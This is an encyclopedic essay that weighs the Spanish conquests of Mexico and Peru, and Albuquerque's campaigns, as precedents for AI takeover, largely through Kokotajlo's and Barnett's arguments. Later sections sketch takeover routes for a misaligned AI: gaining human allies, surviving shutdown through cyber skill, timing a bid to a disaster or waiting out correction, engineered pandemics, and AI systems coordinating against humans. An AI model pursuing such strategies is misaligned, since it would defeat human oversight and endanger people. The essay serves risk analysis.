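# Differences between the conquistadors and AI systems seeking human allies

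## How a few hundred Spaniards conquered with local allies, and what is inferred about AI

The conquistadors were the leaders and members of the private Spanish expeditions that conquered much of the Americas in the sixteenth century. Two of these expeditions brought down the largest empires there. Hernán Cortés took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1521, and Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor in 1532. Cortés had landed with about 500 soldiers and Pizarro had 168 men. Both came to depend on local allies who far outnumbered the Spaniards.

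Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence treat these conquests as a precedent for an AI takeover, in which one or more misaligned AI systems gain power over humanity that humans can no longer take back. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The conquistadors started with very little, so their conquests cast doubt on the objection that a new AI system, starting with almost nothing, could hardly defeat everyone else. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a post by Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) for the research group AI Impacts, sets out the parallel at length, and much of the later discussion goes back to it.

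In this comparison, an ally is a person, group or state that, for its own reasons, helps another party gain power, whether or not it knows that party's final aim. A Mexican city-state that marched with Cortés fits this definition, as would a company or government faction that helped an AI system.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519, after the island's governor cancelled his commission, and landed on the Gulf coast in April with about 500 soldiers, some 100 sailors, a dozen or so horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire was an alliance of three cities, of which Tenochtitlan was the strongest. It drew tribute from several million people and mostly left their local rulers in place, though many of those rulers resented it. The Totonacs of Cempoala, near the coast, joined Cortés first. Tlaxcala, an independent state and an old enemy of the Aztecs, fought him for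 18 days, during which he lost about a fifth of his men. It then made peace and became his most important ally.

On 8 November 1519 the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma II, let the Spaniards and their allies into Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people. Cortés took him hostage and tried to govern through him. Cortés said he did this within days of arriving, but modern historians doubt that it happened so early. In the spring of 1520 Cortés left for the coast, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and took the survivors into his own. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city revolted. The Spaniards fled across the causeways on the night of 30 June and lost between 400 and 1,000 men.

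Tlaxcala took in the survivors. From there Cortés rebuilt his coalition city by city, while smallpox killed people on all sides. The final assault on Tenochtitlan began in May 1521. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The city surrendered on 13 August.

The familiar figure of "a few hundred Spaniards" applies only to the start of this campaign. In all, some 2,500 to 3,000 Spanish foot soldiers took part, and about 1,800 Spaniards died.

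### Peru, 1532–1572

Pizarro had a royal licence to conquer Peru and Cortés's example to follow. He also interviewed Cortés beforehand, according to a nineteenth-century history of both conquests that Kokotajlo read for a follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*. The Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

The Inca empire had perhaps 10 to 16 million inhabitants. Atahualpa and Huáscar, two sons of the previous emperor, had just fought a civil war over the succession, which Atahualpa won. Pizarro arrived with 106 men on foot and 62 on horseback, promised that he came in peace, and invited Atahualpa to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca on 16 November 1532. Atahualpa came with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards, who had hidden around the plaza, opened fire and charged. They killed 2,000 people or more and captured Atahualpa without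 losing a Spaniard. The army outside the town did not counterattack. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for eight months, then executed him in July 1533.

The Huanca, the Cañari, the Chachapoya and other peoples who had suffered under Inca rule or in the civil war sided with the Spaniards. When Pizarro took Cusco, the Inca capital, in November 1533, he had 250 to 300 Spaniards and at least 40,000 native allies. He put a young prince, Manco Inca, on the throne as a puppet ruler. Manco rebelled in 1536, besieged the Spaniards in Cusco, and early in 1537 beat a force of 100 Spaniards and some 30,000 allies at Ollantaytambo. He never retook Cusco, but an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

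An argument from the conquests to an AI with human allies rests mainly on Tenochtitlan, which fell to a huge army in which Spaniards were a small minority, and on the decades in which Spaniards and their allies held Peru after the ambush at Cajamarca. The ambush itself is weaker evidence because a tiny Spanish force won by surprise, with little native help.

### How many allies for each Spaniard

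If 80,000 to 200,000 allies fought beside 1,000 Spaniards at the siege of Tenochtitlan, there were 80 to 200 allies for each Spaniard. The true ratio could lie well outside that range. Estimates of the Spanish force run from about 1,000 to nearly 1,400, and some estimates of the allied force are as low as 50,000. With 50,000 allies and 1,400 Spaniards, the ratio would be about 36 to one. Cortés wrote to the king of more than 150,000 allies and about 900 Spaniards, or roughly 167 to one. Bernal Díaz, a soldier in the expedition, gave a much lower count of 24,000 allies in the Spanish camps, or about 26 for each Spaniard.

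The estimates vary partly because the force changed size as contingents arrived and went home, and partly because Spaniards petitioning the crown for rewards tended to play down their allies, while the allied towns stressed their contributions in their own petitions. The ratio of allies to Spaniards is therefore known only to within a factor of several. Even by Díaz's count, though, Spaniards made up less than 4 percent of the coalition. The available figures for Cusco in 1533, which carry the same reservations, give at least 130 allies for each Spaniard.

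### How the conquistadors entered the debate about AI

The comparison grew out of an argument about *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, led an online reading group through the chapter on this question and included a dissenting note by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher.

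Christiano argued that a small group with a new technology normally loses its lead, because the technology spreads and the rest of the world does more research than the group. To outcompete everyone, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity. That would turn a billion dollars' worth of work into ten trillion dollars' worth, which Christiano, in the comments, still called a modest fraction of world output. After a 1,000-fold jump, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a project need not out-produce the world if it can steal, or if it gains control of one well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies. Christiano answered that the project would then have to be better at theft than everyone else, and that he thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by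 force than the firm was to start seizing theirs.

In the same thread a reader, Joshua Fox, cited the Spanish conquests as an example of decisive strategic advantage. He wrote that a few hundred men had conquered a large empire without resupply or reinforcement from the Old World, and that it was no fluke because it happened twice. He was wrong about the supplies, because ships carrying men, horses and powder kept landing at Veracruz, and Cortés had absorbed a second Spanish army. Other readers pointed to disease and hostage-taking, and one noted that far more than a few hundred people did the fighting, since discontented locals had joined in large numbers. Years later Kokotajlo answered that last objection in the thread that Grace had opened. He agreed that the Spaniards had help from local rebels, but said an AI would too. He suggested that a takeover might look like a world war between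 human factions, with an AI advising one of them and somehow in charge when it ended.

In his post of February 2020, Kokotajlo credited Fox's comment with the basic idea and turned this reply into a general claim. He argued that small forces have occasionally conquered large parts of the world even though they held a minuscule fraction of its resources, had only somewhat better technology and cunning, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought among themselves. To the two American cases he added Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons. Plague and civil war played no part there, so the case is evidence against explanations that depend on conditions peculiar to the Americas. It is a weaker precedent for takeover, because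 Afonso had more support from home, had better ships than his opponents, and did not aim to rule the empires he fought.

Three hand-picked successes could mislead. Kokotajlo argued that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there is no long list of failed attempts on comparable targets. Asked later about conquistadors who failed, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered, found little and starved, and added that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly met the same fate.

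Kokotajlo thought that technology explained only part of the result. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. He thought they would have lacked the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic skill, which he attributed to experience, since Spaniards had been through such encounters before in the Caribbean and the Canary Islands and their opponents had not. No AI would have experience of taking over the world, but he suggested that greater intelligence might make up for that. He added that if he had overrated the Spaniards' skill, his conclusion would be stronger, because an even smaller advantage would have been enough. That follows only if nothing else, such as disease, made up the difference.

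Kokotajlo acknowledged that he was not a historian, that he had worked from encyclopedia articles, and that a few cases prove nothing about AI, even if they are suggestive. After readers pressed him on the role of disease, he restricted the claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the restriction after reading three histories.

### Conquest as a diplomatic process

Kokotajlo's short talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, given on 28 June 2020, described the view he had been arguing against. On that view, an AI starts out in a laboratory with little money and few resources, and can take over only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would require godlike intelligence or technology. Christiano's arithmetic follows similar but more careful reasoning, although he was writing more about economic competition than about war.

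Kokotajlo instead modeled military takeover as a matter of persuading people to obey. A would-be ruler does this partly by beating rivals in battle and partly by being a better Schelling point, the choice people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. A conqueror can start small and overcome rivals gradually, because each victory brings allies who fight in the next battle. Some rivals change sides after a defeat and some without a fight.

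If a coalition of 500 fighters doubled with every success, it would have more than 100,000 after eight successes. At each stage, the conqueror would only have to beat the next opponent, not be stronger than everyone else put together. Real coalitions do not grow so regularly, but the campaign of 1520 and 1521 roughly followed this pattern. Cortés beat the smaller Aztec tributaries around Tlaxcala, and others joined him once he seemed able to protect them. At Texcoco, one of the empire's three ruling cities, he installed a friendly prince and gained a base on the lake.

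The same mechanism can also drive allies away. Midway through the siege, the Aztecs won a battle on the causeways, captured more than sixty Spaniards and sacrificed them in sight of their comrades. By Díaz's account, all but about 200 of the 24,000 allies then went home. They returned about twelve days later, after an Aztec prophecy of the Spaniards' destruction had failed. The Aztecs also sought allies of their own. After the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan, Aztec envoys offered Tlaxcala peace and prosperity if it would turn on them, but Tlaxcala refused. The model explains how a small force can win, though such a force may still lose.

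In the discussion of the talk, Kokotajlo said that from an inventory of the Spaniards' equipment he would have guessed they could beat a force about ten times their size, but they defeated empires some ten thousand times larger. He agreed with a reader who suggested that a fixed multiplier was the wrong way to model their advantage, because conquest resembles an epidemic if each conquest helps with the next. In that model, once the advantage passes some threshold, the extent of the conquest depends more on the size of the population than on the size of the advantage.

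Others doubted that conquests snowball. One participant cited Matthew Restall's history *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to point out that the native peoples were rivals who sought outside help against one another, and that the Spaniards ruled for years through existing local elites. A reader inferred that local support is easy to win at the start of a war, but that holding the country afterwards takes a lot of resources. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had sent native armies against neighbouring states as soon as the Aztecs fell, and that empires could not exist if territory usually took more resources than it yielded. Participants in the thread explained that no empire has covered the world because communication and cohesion get harder with size, and that large premodern empires seem to have stopped growing at around 60 million people. On this evidence, the snowball model fits regional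 conquest better than world conquest.

### Patel, Sheppard and the meaning of "conquered"

The comparison reached a wider audience on 1 October 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the military historian Si Sheppard about both conquests. Patel (2026) complained in *Si Sheppard* that people treat AI takeover as unprecedented science fiction. He said it would not be the first time that an alien force with motives the defenders barely understood had used better technology and diplomatic cunning to take over a much larger and older order. The parallel is Patel's own, and most of the conversation is about history.

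Patel notes that Spaniards won battles against odds of 100 or even 1,000 to one, and that natives made up upwards of 99 percent of the forces on the Spaniards' own side. These two figures apply to different kinds of battle. The long odds belong to encounters such as Cajamarca, which the Spaniards fought nearly alone. Where allies were present, the odds were far shorter, and at Tenochtitlan the two armies were of broadly similar size. A difference of one percentage point in the native share also roughly doubles the number of allies per Spaniard. Kokotajlo had put the native share of Cortés's army at 98 percent, which means 49 allies for each Spaniard, while 99 percent means 99.

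One reader of *predictions questions about conquistadors* disputed that Europeans had "conquered" anything in the years usually given. The reader argued that Cortés and Pizarro destroyed two fairly new and unpopular empires with local help, and that most people in those lands lived outside Spanish control for a long time afterwards. Kokotajlo accepted most of these facts but kept the word. He answered that people have been conquered once they have no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive.

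That answer fits the definition of AI takeover, which depends on whether humans can take power back, not on how much an AI visibly controls. It also makes conquests harder to date. Manco Inca had besieged Cusco and was still winning battles more than four years after Pizarro seized the emperor at Cajamarca, so the Inca plainly did not lose their chance to retake power on the day of the seizure.

### The argument in premises

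The argument uses the term "capability gap", which is how far one side's weapons, knowledge or skill exceed those of its opponents.

1. In Mexico and Peru, small forces with a modest capability gap overthrew empires.
2. They did so largely through local allies.
3. A misaligned AI could have a comparable edge over its opponents and could find human allies.
4. Therefore an AI takeover does not require overwhelming power.

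The conclusion is about what is possible, not how likely a takeover is or how often an AI that tried one would fail.

The conquests are a counterexample to the general rule that a conqueror must be stronger than all its opponents combined. The first two premises are enough to establish this, whatever AI turns out to be like. Treating the conquests as a precedent for AI also requires the third premise, which Kokotajlo supports with examples. Better software for piloting drones, cyberattack, military intelligence or propaganda might give an AI its edge without any new physical technology. Its allies might be a human faction that takes the AI's advice, defeats rival factions and finds at the end that the AI is in control.

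### When a difference counts against the comparison

Conquistadors and AI systems differ in many ways, but most of those differences don't affect the comparison. An argument from precedent assumes that whatever caused the first outcome, or an equivalent, is present in the new case. A difference therefore weakens the comparison when it is real, concerns something that helped the conquistadors win, and leaves the AI without a substitute. A difference is relevant if it weakens the comparison in this way, or if it strengthens the comparison by giving an AI an advantage the conquistadors lacked.

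The Spaniards' native language was Spanish, which is not true of AI systems. This difference is real but unimportant, because Cortés's potential allies didn't understand Spanish. Being able to talk to them did matter, and at first Cortés relied on two interpreters. Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom the Spaniards called Doña Marina, translated Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, into Maya, and Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard, translated Maya into Spanish. If we describe the feature as the ability to talk to potential allies, it did help bring about the conquest, but AI systems have an obvious substitute because they can translate. This trivial example shows that our assessment of a difference can depend on how we describe the feature, and that it is useful to describe a feature by what it did.

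Importance is usually the hardest of the three to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, but comparing cases helps. Kokotajlo judged in *predictions questions about conquistadors* that the small fleet Cortés built for the lake around Tenochtitlan was extremely important and perhaps necessary. Pizarro won without one, so ships helped take an island city but were not a general requirement for success.

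The differences that people actually propose are more serious than language, and they challenge different premises. If disease, or steel and horses, mostly explain the conquests, then the conquests no longer show that a modest advantage can achieve a lot, which weakens premise 1. The allies would also have mattered less, which weakens premise 2. Premise 3 is challenged by what people know about their opponent. Atahualpa had never met anything like Pizarro's company, whereas people build AI systems, study them and discuss takeover in advance, which might deny an AI a comparable advantage. The other half of premise 3 concerns the terms of an alliance. Tlaxcala bargained with men who wanted gold, land and titles, and it is unclear what an AI could offer or whether anyone would trust the offer.

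Monitoring and shutdown also cast doubt on the comparable edge in premise 3. An AI's developers could perhaps shut it down everywhere it runs, whereas no Aztec official could halt the Spaniards by command. An AI's lack of a body makes the step from premise 2 to premise 3 less certain. Cortés's men fought beside their allies and could threaten them in person, while an AI would need people or machines to carry out every physical act.

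Copying and speed, however, give AI systems an advantage over the conquistadors. A trained AI model is made up of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run it. Many copies, or instances, can run from the same weights at once. Cortés could not be in Tenochtitlan and on the coast at the same time, and his deputy lost him the city while he was away.

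## Disease, steel and horses, and what an AI would have instead

If smallpox was the main reason Mexico and Peru fell, the conquests are little evidence of what a small force can do with a modest advantage. Matthew Barnett, who summarised Kokotajlo's post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, raised this objection in the post's comments. He and Kokotajlo argued at length, and ultimately disagreed about how much power a society loses when most of its people die.

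### Barnett's objection and Kokotajlo's replies

Barnett complained that Kokotajlo had explained the conquests by technology and cunning and had barely mentioned disease. Reading Alfred Crosby, Jared Diamond, Charles Mann and others had convinced him that Old World infections were the main cause. Europeans had lived with smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus for centuries, while Native Americans had not. By some estimates, these diseases eventually killed 90 to 95 percent of the native population. Barnett thought Africa confirmed his point. Many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas, but Africans already had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried, and Europeans could not conquer these societies until the late nineteenth century.

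Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and won Tlaxcala as an ally before smallpox arrived. The epidemic also killed people on both sides, since nearly everyone who fought was native. Without it there would have been more warriors, but he expected that about half of them would have fought for Cortés. If disease kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there doesn't show that their other advantages were too small.

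Kokotajlo had claimed that a force with a small edge in technology and cunning could take over "a region 10,000 times its size". He relied most on the calculation that, even if disease killed 90 percent of the region's people and reduced its strength by the same proportion, the invaders would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times their size. The claim would then hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he thought such times were common enough for it to remain almost as interesting.

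Barnett thought that a society that loses nine tenths of its people would keep less than a tenth of its power, because its chain of command would collapse and it would hardly be a civilization any more. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if 90 percent of Spaniards had died. Kokotajlo could not, because he thought the Incas would have lacked the technology and experience.

Another participant quantified the disagreement. Kokotajlo assumed that losing 90 percent of its population reduces a society's power by about 90 percent, while Barnett seemed to assume a reduction of 99.9 percent or more. On Barnett's assumption, an opponent 10,000 times the size of the Spanish force becomes only as strong as one ten times its size. Kokotajlo later thought the Spaniards' equipment alone could overcome about that ratio. Steel and horses would then have been enough to defeat the survivors,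 whereas Kokotajlo's assumption leaves a factor of 100 unexplained.

The starting figure of 10,000 depends on who counts as an opponent. *4 Myths About When Montezuma Met Cortés* (Rotondi, 2022) gives an estimate of 6 million people under Aztec rule, which is 12,000 for each soldier who landed with Cortés. But that total includes children and the subject peoples who joined him. Counting only the inhabitants of Tenochtitlan gives about 400 per soldier. In Peru, according to *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025), only 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled an empire of 8 to 10 million. That is about 600 Incas for each of Pizarro's men, compared with roughly 50,000 to 60,000 inhabitants of the empire. The narrow counts are too low, because many subjects fought for their rulers. Still, choosing a narrow count over a broad one changes the ratio more than an epidemic that killed half the population would.

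### When smallpox came and whom it killed

Barnett and Kokotajlo argued mostly about a death toll of 90 percent, but the epidemic that struck during Cortés's campaign killed far fewer people. In *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995), the historian McCaa compared a wide range of sixteenth-century texts and rejected another historian's claim that the outbreak had been mild. He estimated that between a tenth and a half of the people died, with the true share perhaps near the middle of that range. Central Mexico did lose more than half of its people, and some large regions lost over 90 percent, but this took the whole century and resulted from repeated epidemics and harsh treatment under Spanish rule. Kokotajlo eventually made a similar point, guessing that about half had died at the time. If 30 percent died and power fell in proportion, Kokotajlo's ratio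 would drop only from 10,000 to 7,000.

Smallpox reached Mexico in April or May 1520 with the fleet that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, so Barnett was wrong to suppose that it was already widespread there when Cortés arrived. It spread inland through Tlaxcala and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. It therefore played no part in the Spaniards' entry into the city or in their expulsion by the Aztecs on 30 June, but it arrived before their successful siege.

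Kokotajlo also believed Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months before the epidemic. The historian Matthew Restall doubts that Cortés controlled even Tenochtitlan. Rotondi reports Restall's point that during the 235 days the Spaniards spent there, none of them wrote to the king or anyone else outside the city about controlling it. Moctezuma went on receiving ambassadors and tribute and, by Cortés's own account, moved around with at least 3,000 men. Cañizares-Esguerra, reviewing Restall's book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, accepts his conclusion that Moctezuma was not a prisoner.

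If Restall is right, Cortés's main achievement before the epidemic was his alliance with Tlaxcala. It is also the achievement most relevant to the comparison with AI. The Tlaxcalans joined him in 1519, before his rivals' fleet brought smallpox to the Mexican mainland, so disease cannot explain why he found allies.

Smallpox did help Cortés and his allies win. Barnett's point about the chain of command holds even at the lower death toll. McCaa explains that almost everyone in a household fell ill at once, so nobody could prepare food or nurse the sick, and many people starved. Nursing makes a large difference with smallpox. In a Hopi outbreak in 1898 and 1899, 6 percent of the patients who accepted care died, compared with a death rate of 74 percent in a settlement that declined it. Most Spaniards had survived the disease in childhood and were immune.

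The epidemic also killed Cuitlahuac, the Aztec ruler who had expelled the Spaniards, after eighty days on the throne. New Aztec rulers usually raided subject towns to secure their obedience, but Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no chance to do so before Cortés began to win the towns over one by one. When the Spaniards returned to Texcoco in early 1521, they met no resistance, partly because many warriors were still too weak to fight, according to Díaz.

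Kokotajlo was right that allied leaders died too. One was Maxixcatzin of Tlaxcala, who had argued for staying loyal to Cortés after the flight from Tenochtitlan. But these deaths did not hurt both sides equally. Cortés wrote to the king that many chieftains were dying and that their people wanted him to choose replacements. He had reason to exaggerate, because he was justifying his usurpation of royal authority, but if his account is even partly true, the epidemic let him install rulers who owed him their positions. It also killed the Aztecs' most successful commander.

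In Peru, an epidemic before the Spanish invasion killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his designated heir around 1526, and civil war between Atahualpa and Huáscar followed. Barnett took the disease to be smallpox that had spread south from Spanish settlements in Panama and Colombia, but that diagnosis is uncertain. A research report by the InterAmerican Institute revisits an argument the Peruvian historian Pablo Patrón made in 1894, that the disease was bartonellosis, which is still endemic in the Andes. If Patrón was right, Pizarro benefited from a local epidemic, which fits Kokotajlo's view that ordinary disorder can be enough. Kokotajlo added that the Incas were already recovering from the epidemic when Pizarro arrived.

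Before he read any histories, Kokotajlo was 80 percent confident that he would come to think Cortés had more than a one in ten chance of winning without disease. Afterwards he did think so, and thought the chance might be above one half. A one in ten chance is enough to support his claim that small forces occasionally conquer large regions, but it is low enough that disease may still have made the difference.

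He suggested the Black Death as a further test. It killed a comparable share of Europeans, and he predicted, without having checked, that small groups of outsiders had rarely taken over governments afterwards. If that is correct, mass death alone is not enough to make such takeovers likely. The test is imperfect because the Black Death struck neighbouring states alike, whereas the Spaniards were largely immune to the diseases that killed the people around them.

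### The ranking of weapons

In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo had also guessed how much each kind of weapon mattered. He ranked steel armour first, then horses, steel weapons and guns, and gave himself a 20 percent chance of having the order exactly right. After his reading, he moved horses to the top and left the rest in order. He noted that the Aztecs never quite mastered pikes, the long spears that stop a cavalry charge, and he thought pikes were probably their best available defence.

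Restall gives the steel sword more credit, judging it worth more than a horse, a gun and a mastiff together (*Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, quoted in *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors*, Far Outliers, 2012). The obsidian weapons of Mexico were shorter and more brittle, and the clubs and copper-tipped axes of the Andes were shorter and blunter. A Spaniard could fight for hours and kill many opponents while suffering only bruises and light wounds.

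Restall and Kokotajlo agree that handguns were of limited use. Humidity ruined the powder, and a man with a harquebus, the heavy handgun of the time, was lucky to fire one shot before he had to use it as a club. Pizarro had only about a dozen, according to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*. Kokotajlo thought cannons were more useful, mostly for knocking down fortifications.

No single ranking of disease, steel and horses is likely to hold for every battle. Horses could scatter a crowd in an open plaza, but according to the American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico*, they were not much use in the streets of Tenochtitlan because the defenders threw weapons down on them from the rooftops. Cortés decided he would have to destroy the city to take it.

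His most important weapon there was a fleet he did not have when he landed. Thirteen brigantines, small ships with sails, oars and guns, gave him control of Lake Texcoco. His forces cut the aqueducts, and the ships kept food and water from reaching the island, so the defenders slowly starved. Mira Caballos (2021) finds that the fleet used a third of the Spaniards and most of their artillery, and that some 2,000 canoes from Texcoco accompanied it.

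Spaniards designed the brigantines, but native allies did most of the work. Tlaxcalans felled and shaped the timber under a Spanish shipwright, Martín López. At least 8,000 porters then carried the parts more than 60 miles over the mountains, and 20,000 warriors guarded them. At Texcoco, about 40,000 people dug a canal 9,100 feet long in fifty days so that the ships could reach the lake. It therefore makes little sense to divide credit for the victory between technology and allies, since the Spaniards knew how to build a warship but could not have built this fleet in time without tens of thousands of other people.

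### Devereaux's case for an enormous gap

Bret Devereaux, a military historian, thinks the technological gap was far larger than Kokotajlo supposed. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), his series of essays on a historical strategy game, he calls the European conquest of the Americas "wildly overdetermined". He argues that disease, steel, horses, ocean-going ships and dense, disciplined formations would each alone have given almost any complex Old World farming society a probably overwhelming advantage.

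Most of these advantages were ancient. A Roman or Han Chinese army that crossed the ocean fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of them. Devereaux puts Native American armies thousands of years behind in military technology, though often not in other kinds. He concludes that the first Old World society to land an army in the Americas was very likely to conquer them.

This seems to contradict Restall, who explains the conquest mostly by disease, native disunity and Spanish steel. He thinks Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing. He adds that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, citing the early attempts on Yucatán, the first campaigns into the northern mountains of Oaxaca and a journey into Amazonia. Kokotajlo counted few failures because he looked only for attempts to conquer empires.

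The two historians are partly answering different questions. Devereaux asks whether some Old World society would eventually have conquered the Americas, however many armies it took, while Restall asks whether particular companies of a few hundred men would have succeeded. An argument about AI takeover from a small start depends on Restall's question, and the evidence supports his answer. The Spaniards were nearly wiped out on the night they fled Tenochtitlan, even though they had their swords, armour and horses.

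Devereaux's view is still a problem for premise 1, that the capability gap was modest. When a reader quoted it to him, Kokotajlo saw no strong conflict. He agreed that technology was the main factor and claimed only that diplomatic and strategic skill was also needed. He called the advantage modest because armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder ran short. A gap of thousands of years can be compatible with a modest advantage, because the age of a technology is a poor guide to how many opponents one soldier can beat with it. But if we accept Devereaux's description, the conquests are evidence about a large military advantage that the defenders could not eliminate in the time they had, and an AI would need an advantage that is equally hard to match.

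### Afonso de Albuquerque as a test without epidemics

The best test of how much disease and civil war mattered is a conquest that had neither. Kokotajlo offered Afonso de Albuquerque's campaign in the Indian Ocean as an example. Albuquerque used local allies and usually fought outnumbered, and his opponents also had guns, steel and horses.

*The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* describes his plan to conquer and fortify a few places that controlled trade between regions: Hormuz, Malacca, Aden and a central position in India. Mastery of the sea, poor island bases and occasional alliances had proved too fragile. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. At Malacca, his men turned back war elephants with pikes and then built a European-style fortress, a type that Arab News calls virtually invincible.

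Kokotajlo wrote that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, which overstates his success. Aden was too strongly defended for him to take, according to About the North's *Afonso de Albuquerque*, and he secured Hormuz only in 1515, after failed attacks in 1507 and 1508. According to the Encyclopaedia Iranica, he had authority to offer the Shah of Iran a joint war against Egypt's Mamluk rulers and a division of the Near East, but the Shah was unimpressed by the failures at Hormuz and showed no interest. This fits Kokotajlo's model of conquest as diplomacy.

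Barnett did not think we could learn much about AI takeover from the case, because Albuquerque had mainly captured trading ports and successful military campaigns are common in history. He also thought the Portuguese took only ports because there was no devastating epidemic. Kokotajlo objected that Malacca was a city-state with many more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. He added that Europeans later conquered India, and that the British were heavily outnumbered at Plassey in 1757, the battle that won them their first major territory there. Barnett answered that this was centuries later, when Europe's technological lead had grown.

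A fleet can supply a fortress in a captured port, and the garrison does not have to govern anyone beyond its walls. The state inland keeps its ruler, its taxes and most of its army, and can fight again. At Tenochtitlan and Cusco, by contrast, the invaders and their allies took over the centre of government. Albuquerque's campaign is therefore good evidence that a small force with a moderate advantage can seize valuable positions from well-armed opponents, but weak evidence that it can put a whole society beyond recovery, as an AI takeover would.

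Albuquerque had no plan to rule the inland empires and never tried to conquer them, so we do not know whether the lack of smallpox would have stopped him. His advantage at sea also made ports the natural target. Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?* explains that the economic historian Philip Hoffman credits gunpowder technology with letting relatively small numbers of Europeans take over much of the world. That may be true of later centuries, but it does not fit Pizarro, who had a dozen handguns, or Albuquerque, whose enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did.

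### What could take the place of disease

Smallpox helped the Spaniards in their conquests, at least in Mexico, without their planning it. Switching on a new AI system does not make people ill, so it would not bring the AI the same accidental help.

Kokotajlo suggested that ordinary disorder could take the place of disease. He argued that the important thing was that the conquistadors could find local factions willing to help them overthrow the main power. Civil wars, rebellions and wars between great powers produce such factions all the time. The conquest of Mexico supports his argument, since the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans had reasons to join Cortés before anyone fell ill.

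But besides creating an opening for alliances, the epidemic weakened the strongest opponent and killed its leader, while the invaders stayed healthy. A modern war could do something similar to one country, but rarely to every country strong enough to intervene. An AI that gained control of one state would still face the others, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had no distant equals who might have come to drive the Spaniards out. Ordinary disorder would therefore substitute better for the political divisions in Mexico and Peru than for smallpox.

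Barnett also objected that if a takeover is possible only in a society already in disarray, then the cause of the disarray is the more important danger, and nothing guarantees that AI will arrive at such a time. Kokotajlo suggested that an AI might arrange for a disaster to coincide with its bid for power. An AI could also wait for one, if its developers did not correct or replace it first.

Barnett himself concluded from the conquests that AI systems might use engineered pandemics against people. Such a disease would leave the AI unharmed, much as smallpox spared most of the Spaniards. He wanted researchers to study this risk separately from the question of whether small forces with slightly better technology can conquer empires. Kokotajlo agreed that it deserved thought. The drawback for an AI fighting alongside human allies would be that they could catch the disease too.

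### What could take the place of steel

The Aztecs could not make steel, and they had no time to learn during a two-year war. An AI's opponents would have modern weapons from the start, and nothing suggests an AI's allies would have better ones. Kokotajlo replied that superior software could provide the advantage, for example in targeting for missile defence. An AI that was ahead in science might also design new weapons, though he thought a takeover might not need them.

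The reply is more plausible given what steel did for the conquistadors. In Restall's account, it repeatedly let them hold out until native allies could save them, so it did not have to defeat an empire alone. An AI likewise would not need software that could overpower every army. Skill at breaking into computer networks, for example, could help it survive an attempt to stop it and make it valuable to a government at war.

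Opponents can catch up quickly with an advantage in software, which they could not do with steel in Mexico. Once defenders find out how an attack on their network worked, they can often repair the flaw. Other developers can train a model of similar ability. Christiano argues that new technology spreads before a small group can exploit it, and his argument is especially strong for software.

How long an AI's lead would last depends on how close rival models are in ability. If they are close, the lead might disappear within months, very unlike the gap that Devereaux describes.

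Released models only partly show how close the rivals are, because the leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released. If one of those were misaligned, its advantage over the AI systems available to most governments and companies could be larger than released models suggest, though rival developers would have unreleased models too. Overall ability is also not the same as skill in war or politics. A small overall difference could be decisive in one task, such as finding flaws in software, and irrelevant in another.

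Kokotajlo expected a world with many competing AI systems. He thought that even if humans controlled most of them, one that was somewhat better than the rest might still take over. The conquests give this only limited support, because the Aztecs and Incas had no steel or cavalry of their own, whereas human defenders would have AI systems perhaps almost as capable as the attacker.

Much then depends on whether the other systems would defend people. Kokotajlo expected AI systems to be good at coordinating with one another. He pointed out that the conquistadors completed their conquests while fighting among themselves, and that no local ruler exploited their quarrels well enough to win. If rival AI systems cooperated against humans, even a narrow gap in capability between them would not protect people. But if the rivals reliably served their users, a misaligned system would have to overcome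 opponents that could also find flaws, analyse intelligence and plan.

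## Whether people would know they are dealing with an AI

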